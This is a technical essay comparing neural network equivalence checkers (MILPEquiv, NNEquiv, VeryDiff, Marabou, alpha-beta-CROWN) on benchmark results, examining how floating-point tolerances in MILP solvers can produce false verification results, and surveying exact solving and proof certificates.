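In 2021, Teuber, Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz compared MILPEquiv, the MILP equivalence checker that three of them had published the year before, with their new checker NNEquiv, which enumerates the linear pieces of both networks. The table gives the time each took to prove equivalence, with a limit of three hours.

| Original and copy | Property | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
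| Aircraft network 1, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 167 s | Timed out |
| Aircraft network 1, student | ε = 0.05 | 85 s | Timed out |
| Aircraft network 2, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 327 s | Timed out |
| Aircraft network 2, student | ε = 0.05 | 109 s | 320 s |
| Digits, large | ε = 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digits, small | Top-1 | 14 s | 3.5 s |
| Digits, medium | Top-1 | 95 s | 3.9 s |
| Digits, large | Top-1 | 13 s | 26 s |
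| Digits, larger | Top-1 | 707 s | 386 s |

MILPEquiv failed on three of the four aircraft pairs but won on four of the five digit pairs. The aircraft networks have five inputs and the digit networks have 64. Teuber and colleagues found that NNEquiv's linear programs took about ten times as long for the digit networks as for the aircraft networks. They suggest that NNEquiv did better on the aircraft networks because it can use the layer structure to decide what to refine, whereas a general MILP solver receives only a list of constraints.

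Each input region was chosen to be difficult for the first version of NNEquiv, partly to measure how much later improvements helped. The regions are therefore not a neutral sample, but any bias between the two tools should have favoured MILPEquiv.

In the same paper, Teuber and colleagues tested how well the tools find counterexamples. For each of the nine pairs, they sampled random inputs until they had 100 on which the two networks were not equivalent, and built a region around each. Within two minutes per region, NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 of the 900 regions and MILPEquiv in 305. A version of MILPEquiv that skipped the slow computation of neuron bounds found one in 315. The average time per counterexample was 2.7 seconds for NNEquiv, 14.9 for MILPEquiv and 7.2 for the version without bounds.

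They attribute the gap to MILPEquiv's slow search for a first valid assignment, which supplying a starting point would avoid. Here the centre of every region was a known counterexample, so running both networks on the 900 centres would have settled the test almost at once. The test measures how quickly each tool finds an assignment without a starting point, which is a real but easily fixed weakness of MILPEquiv.

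### The 2024 comparison

The 2024 tests added three tools. Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN are general verifiers, which Teuber and colleagues applied to equivalence by joining the two networks into one. The third, VeryDiff, is their own. Each tool had two minutes per query and one processor thread. The aircraft queries used ε = 0.05 and the digit queries used ε = 1.

| Tool | Aircraft, proofs | Aircraft, counterexamples | Digits, proofs | Digits, counterexamples |
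|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7 | 28 |

There were 306 aircraft queries and 701 digit queries. MILPEquiv timed out so often on the digit queries that Teuber and colleagues ran it on only the first 400. They also removed every query whose centre was already a counterexample, which they had not done in 2021, so this is a fairer test of counterexample search. MILPEquiv still did badly, at least on the aircraft networks.

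On the aircraft queries that both tools in each comparison settled, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of about 7,200 than MILPEquiv, 141 than Marabou, 37 than NNEquiv and 15 than alpha-beta-CROWN. The gap with alpha-beta-CROWN is partly due to hardware, because that tool normally runs on a GPU and here had a single CPU thread. It still found more counterexamples on the digits than any other tool, and Teuber and colleagues suspect this is because it begins with a fast attack.

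NeuroDiff was tested separately, on the easier one-output property that its code checks. It proved 121 aircraft queries and found 79 counterexamples, while VeryDiff proved 169 and found 161. For δ-top-1 equivalence on the particle-jet classifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 18 queries and VeryDiff proved 77.

Teuber and colleagues left the Z3 method of Eleftheriadis and colleagues out of their comparison, arguing that alpha-beta-CROWN outperforms SMT solvers at verifying neural networks. This is reasonable for finding the fastest tool, but it means their table does not compare the two-network MILP with the two-network SMT formula.

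### Why the results don't give the price of a maximum

Marabou, which only decides whether a violation exists, settled 219 aircraft queries, while MILPEquiv settled 19. Searching for the largest violation may not explain this gap, because MILPEquiv may not have been doing so in these tests.

The results Kleine Büning and colleagues published in 2020 come from their radius program, which sets a small threshold for the violation instead of maximising it. The 2021 paper does not state which objective MILPEquiv had in its tests, but it reports running times for ε between 0.005 and 500. MILPEquiv took longer as ε became smaller, and at ε = 0.05 and below it timed out on three of the four aircraft pairs.

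A full maximisation should take the same time for every ε, because the program that maximises d does not contain ε. The engineer compares ε with the result only afterwards. Teuber and colleagues explain the increase in running time by saying that a tighter ε needs more branching, which is true only if the search uses ε.

The slow search for a first valid assignment supports the same conclusion. When the program only maximises d, every input in the region gives a valid assignment, except for near-ties in the top-1 case. When it requires a violation above ε, only counterexamples do, so the solver's whole task is to find one. This is weaker evidence, because a general solver can be slow to find even an easy assignment. Reading the objective in the 2020 tool's public code would show how the tool was built, though not necessarily which settings the later tests used.

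So MILPEquiv probably had a threshold in the epsilon-equivalence tests. If so, both sides of the comparison were deciding rather than maximising, and the gap must have other causes.

There are many possible explanations. If MILPEquiv still took up to 20 seconds on each small MILP for its neuron bounds in 2024, six that took the full 20 seconds would have used up the entire two minutes. But switching off the bounds in the 2021 test gained only ten counterexamples, so they can't explain everything. The encoding also matters. Anderson and colleagues sped up Gurobi with extra inequalities that also exist for the maximum of several linear functions, so an engineer could use them for the largest output in a top-1 or Chebyshev score. Gurobi also changes between versions, and Kleine Büning and colleagues used version 8.1.1. In earlier tests on single networks, Gurobi did worse than Reluplex until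 Tjeng and colleagues gave it better bounds.

The researchers who ran both comparisons also built the winning tools. They were unusually well placed to run MILPEquiv properly, since Kern worked on it and on both later papers. But they had little reason to improve a method they were trying to replace, and the 2024 version seems to be much the same as the 2020 one. The results are good evidence that this particular tool is slow, especially on the aircraft networks.

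The other tools differ from each other just as widely. On the digits, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 285 queries, NNEquiv 103 and Marabou 34, although all three stop once they have decided whether the networks are equivalent.

The 2026 global robustness tests by Fukuda and colleagues also compare methods for deciding whether a network is robust. The search stops once the bound on the output difference is below a given limit, so the tests don't measure how much computation it would take to find the exact maximum.

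### A test that would isolate the objective

Researchers could measure the cost directly by keeping the networks, encoding, neuron bounds and solver version the same and changing only the task:

| Run | Objective | The solver stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Full maximisation | Maximise d | The incumbent and the bound meet |
| Guided verdict | Maximise d | The incumbent exceeds ε, or the bound falls to ε |
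| Plain verdict | None; require d to exceed ε by a small tolerance | It finds an assignment or proves that none exists |

The difference between the first two runs is the extra computation needed to find the exact maximum. Comparing the last two shows whether an objective helps the solver reach a verdict, as it seemed to for Bunel and his co-authors.

The tolerance ε has to vary relative to the maximal violation. After one full maximisation has found that maximum, the researchers could set ε to 0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 1.01, 1.1 and 2 times its value. The first two runs should take about equally long when ε is near the maximum, and their times should differ more as ε moves away from it in either direction. A test at a single ε could therefore suggest that maximising adds no time or a great deal, depending on how close that ε is to the maximum.

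Every run that maximises should start from the same valid assignment, such as the one for the region's centre, so that a slow start doesn't distort the result. A MILP solver's running time can also vary a lot with its random seed, so each run needs repeating with several seeds. The pairs should include lightly rounded, heavily pruned and student networks. Some full maximisations will run out of time, and leaving those pairs out would make maximising look faster than it is.

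Existing logs can give a rough answer without new runs, because MILP solvers record the incumbent and the bound as they go. Suppose the logged bound falls to 0.3 after 10 seconds, to 0.25 after 40 seconds and to the maximum of 0.2 after 300 seconds. A verdict at ε = 0.25 would then have taken at most about 40 seconds, and probably less, since a solver given the threshold can discard more cases. In this example, finding the exact maximum takes at least seven times as long as reaching that one verdict. It would be worth the extra time for an engineer who expects to check many tolerances close to 0.2, but not for one who will only need ε = 0.25.

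## Whether the solver's answer can be trusted

Finding the exact maximum is worth the extra time only if the result is correct. MILP search is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but almost all MILP solvers use floating-point numbers, which computers round to a fixed number of digits. To allow for rounding, they accept solutions that break the constraints slightly.

### What counts as a solution

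By default, Gurobi lets a solution break a constraint by up to 0.000001 and counts a variable as an integer if it is within 0.00001 of an integer, according to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. The open-source solver HiGHS has a default tolerance of 0.0000001, according to its *Feasibility and optimality*.

Gurobi's limits are absolute, so they don't scale with the numbers in the problem. An error of 0.000001 degrees is harmless in a steering network, but if R and T typically differ by only about 0.000001, violations are indistinguishable from rounding errors. The tolerance τ that excludes near-ties in R also has to be well above these limits.

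Some problems have no clear answer at this precision. The constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.0000000001 contradict each other, but x = 0 satisfies both within the tolerance, so Gurobi could report the problem as either feasible or infeasible.

A user can check that a solution to a linear program is optimal, up to the tolerances. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* warns that no such simple check exists for a MILP, and that Gurobi can't provide a mathematical proof that the solution it returns is optimal.

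### How a ReLU leaks

The whole-number tolerance matters most in the big-M encoding. The constraint y ≤ M·a should force a neuron's output y to 0 when a = 0. But the solver also accepts a = 0.00001, and then y can be as large as 0.00001·M:

| Bounds on the neuron's sum | Largest output when the correct output is 0 |
|---|---|
| −1,000,000 to 1,000,000 | 10 |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 0.01 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.00001 |

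In a general example of big-M constraints, Gurobi gives nearly the same figures for the first two rows. A leak can also occur when a is just below 1. If a = 0.99999, the output can exceed the sum s by 0.00001 times the size of the lower bound m.

In the earlier worked pair, R(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) and T(x) = 0.8·ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 2. The unstable neuron ReLU(x − 1) has bounds of −1 and 1, and the maximal violation is 0.2. With bounds of −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 instead, the solver could set x = 0 and give this neuron an output of 10. The computed difference would be 0.2·0 − 0.5·10 = −5, so the solver would report a violation of 5 at an input where both networks output 0. With the correct bounds, a leak in this neuron changes the difference by at most 0.000005.

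Tight bounds therefore make the answer more accurate as well as faster to find. If an engineer can't tighten them, Gurobi suggests an indicator constraint, which directly requires y = 0 when a = 0. This may give more accurate solutions but often takes longer. Setting a smaller whole-number tolerance reduces the error without removing it, and Gurobi's *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues* advises that changing tolerances is generally not helpful.

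Very small weights can also cause numerical trouble, because solvers work best when the coefficients are of similar size. Tjeng and colleagues found many weights close to zero in their digit classifier with 500 ReLUs, so they set 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero. This raised the test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The mean verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images timing out fell from 16% to 3%. They suggest that the program became smaller and numerically easier to solve, but they did not measure the two effects separately. In an equivalence check, pruning T would help less, because the program would still contain all of R's small weights.

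### When rounding hides a violation

A leak adds solutions that should not exist, so by itself it can only raise the reported maximum. Rounding can also lead the solver to discard a case that contains a real violation, which is more dangerous because the reported maximum may then be too low.

Gurobi's documentation shows how a solver can wrongly report that a problem has no solution. The example rescales each variable in a test problem by a random factor, which should not affect the optimal value. With factors of up to 1,000, Gurobi finds the original optimum. With factors of up to 10 million, it still finds that value but warns that the solution badly breaks the constraints. With factors of up to 100 million, it reports that the problem is "infeasible or unbounded". If an equivalence query requires a violation above ε, "infeasible" means that the networks are equivalent, so an error like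 this could produce a false proof.

Teuber and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty in 2021 while developing NNEquiv. In one case, their linear-programming solver returned drastically different maxima for the same problem depending on which problems it had solved before, or suddenly reported that the problem was infeasible. They observe that such solvers tend to give unreliable results when only a very small set of points satisfies the constraints, as in the thin pieces that similar networks produce.

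NNEquiv therefore uses 64-bit numbers, and discards a piece of the input region only after a solver that works with exact fractions confirms that the piece is empty. This prevents NNEquiv from wrongly discarding a piece, but it would not catch a maximum that is too low on a piece NNEquiv keeps. A two-network MILP has the same thin cases, so it may have the same problem.

Published work, including *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), has found complete verifiers certifying false statements because of rounding.

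### The network in the proof and the network that runs

Even if the solver made no rounding errors, its answer might not hold for the networks in use, because the MILP describes networks that compute with real numbers, while the networks in use compute with floating-point numbers, usually 32 bits long. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that each operation adds a small rounding error, and that the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. Two devices that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from the same weights.

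According to the same paper, these discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, does not contain enough detail about the implementation to solve the problem, so a few studies verify the network's C code instead. The network can also change when software converts it between formats. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this by using one formal definition of the network, written in the proof assistant Lean, to both run and verify it.

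Knowing the maximal violation helps with this gap. Suppose an engineer can show that rounding changes each output of R and T by at most 0.001, and so changes the difference between matching outputs by at most 0.002. If the maximal violation is 0.2 in the Chebyshev norm, the networks in use differ by at most 0.202, so they are still equivalent at ε = 0.25. A yes-or-no answer at ε = 0.25 would not show whether there was room for the extra 0.002. For top-1 equivalence, rounding can change the chosen class wherever either network is close to a tie, so the proof is only guaranteed to hold for the networks in use where both networks' top classes lead by more than 0.002.

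### Why a violation is easier to check than its absence

An engineer can check a reported violation by running both networks on the input that the solver returns. Using the same software and hardware as in deployment avoids both gaps for that input. In the leak example, both networks give the same output at x = 0, so the reported violation of 5 is false. This check does not prove that the networks are equivalent, so the engineer still has to tighten the bounds and run the solver again.

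Running the worked pair at x = 1 gives a difference of 0.2, which proves that the maximal violation is at least 0.2. The claim that no other input gives a larger violation depends on the solver being right about every case it discarded, and a single wrong bound can make that claim false.

The solver can make this claim checkable by recording why it discarded each case. For the worked pair, the record is short. Let y be the output of the unstable neuron and a its 0-1 variable, so the difference is e = 0.2x − 0.5y. The 0-1 variable b decides whether the violation d equals e or −e:

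| Case | Inequalities to add up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1, so d = e | 0.2 times (y ≥ x − 1), 0.3 times (y ≥ 0) | 0.5y ≥ 0.2x − 0.2, so d ≤ 0.2 |
| b = 0, so d = −e | 0.25 times (y ≤ a), 0.25 times (y ≤ x − a), 0.05 times (x ≤ 2) | 0.5y ≤ 0.2x + 0.1, so d ≤ 0.1 |

A separate program can check this record by multiplying and adding fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers or whether it made rounding errors. The record can become enormous for larger networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a proof from the verifier Marabou depends heavily on the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

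### Exact MILP solving

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes a new mode of the open-source solver SCIP that solves MILPs without tolerances. Computing everything with exact fractions would take too long, so SCIP does much of the work in floating-point arithmetic and always rounds in the safe direction. It solves the linear program exactly when a quick method fails to give a safe bound, and also at certain points in the search, such as when a bound is close to the value at which SCIP could discard the subproblem.

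They compared this mode with ordinary SCIP on a standard set of MILP problems, with a limit of two hours. The table covers the 350 runs that at least one version finished:

| Version of SCIP | Solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 2,731 s |
| Floating-point, with only the features that exact mode supports | 235 | 1,059 s |
| Floating-point, default | 342 | 255 s |

Exact mode is about ten times slower than default SCIP, partly because it lacks some features. Hojny and colleagues report that it is three to four times slower when both modes use the same features. They also say the slowdown can be much larger or smaller on individual problems, so it could be quite different for a two-network MILP.

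SCIP can also write a certificate in the VIPR format, which *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced. The certificate contains the problem, the best solution and a derivation of the bound. The derivation uses steps like those in the table for the worked pair. In *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023), producing, completing and checking the certificates added an average of 57.7% to the running time across 49 problems.

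The certificate doesn't cover presolving, the stage in which SCIP simplifies the problem before the search, so it proves the bound only for the simplified problem. The standard VIPR checker also accepts some information from the solver without verifying it, according to *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023), which uses an SMT solver to check certificates instead. Hojny and colleagues mention another checker, which has itself been formally verified.

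A certificate also can't show that the MILP describes the networks correctly. Floating-point weights are fractions, so an engineer can enter them exactly. But if rounding makes a neuron's upper bound M slightly too small, the program leaves out some inputs, and the certificate is valid for the wrong problem. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents this.

Exact solving is not yet the norm in neural network verification. The robustness verifier in *FocusBranch* (2026) uses Gurobi, which the paper calls the standard choice for complete verification. On the smallest network tested, replacing Gurobi with alpha-beta-CROWN made the verifier ten times slower on average. The paper's guarantees hold only if the solver is sound and complete.

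### Proofs from Marabou

Marabou can produce a proof when it reports that no counterexample exists. The proof is a tree with one branch for each case split. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction, such as "a negative number equals 0". The tree also contains lemmas, which are tighter bounds that Marabou derived while solving.

Marabou's first version of proof production, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), did not cover the tool's preprocessing, and the checker rejected the proofs of 77 branches, probably because of numerical errors. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that proof production works with only some of the tool's features. The checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) comes with a proof of correctness, written in the theorem prover Imandra.

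Large proofs are still a problem. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, shorten them by tracing which lemmas each contradiction uses and deleting the rest. They also delete a lemma if the contradiction still holds with the looser original bound. These are the averages for two of their benchmarks, using the version that deletes both kinds of lemma:

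| | Aircraft networks, before | Aircraft networks, after | Digit classifier, before | Digit classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of multipliers in the proof | 302,021 | 52,890 | 49,202 | 8,820 |
| Verification time | 266 s | 295 s | 1,278 s | 1,583 s |
| Checking time | 66 s | 8 s | 1,633 s | 266 s |

Before the change, checking a proof for a digit network took longer than finding it. Shorter proofs also need less memory. The original version ran out of its 16 GB on 57 of 180 aircraft queries, while the version that deletes only unused lemmas never ran out, but it timed out on 29. The aircraft networks have only 300 ReLUs each, and Isac and colleagues left out competition benchmarks that were too large for Marabou's proof mode.

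Two proposals from 2025 would let other solvers produce similar records. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* describes certificates made of exact fractions and proves that a contradiction among linear constraints on d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, the time to check a certificate grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions, but the paper makes no claims about speed in practice.

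Researchers can also try to prove that the verifier is correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) used the verification language Dafny to do this for the part of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides up the input region. Their proof leaves out the interchangeable routines that check each part of the region, so it doesn't rule out rounding errors in those routines. Hojny and colleagues think it is currently impossible to fully prove a program as complex as SCIP correct, which is why SCIP writes certificates instead.

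### Proving only the upper limit

An engineer can bound the maximal violation without proving every step of the search. In the worked pair, Gurobi could first find the violation of 0.2, and running both networks at x = 1 would confirm it. Exact SCIP or Marabou could then prove that no input gives a difference of 0.21 or more. The two checks would show that the maximal violation lies between 0.2 and 0.21, without relying on Gurobi's arithmetic.

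A proof for 0.21 may also need fewer case splits than one for exactly 0.2. If the engineer only needs equivalence at ε = 0.25, a proof for 0.25 is enough and could be shorter still.
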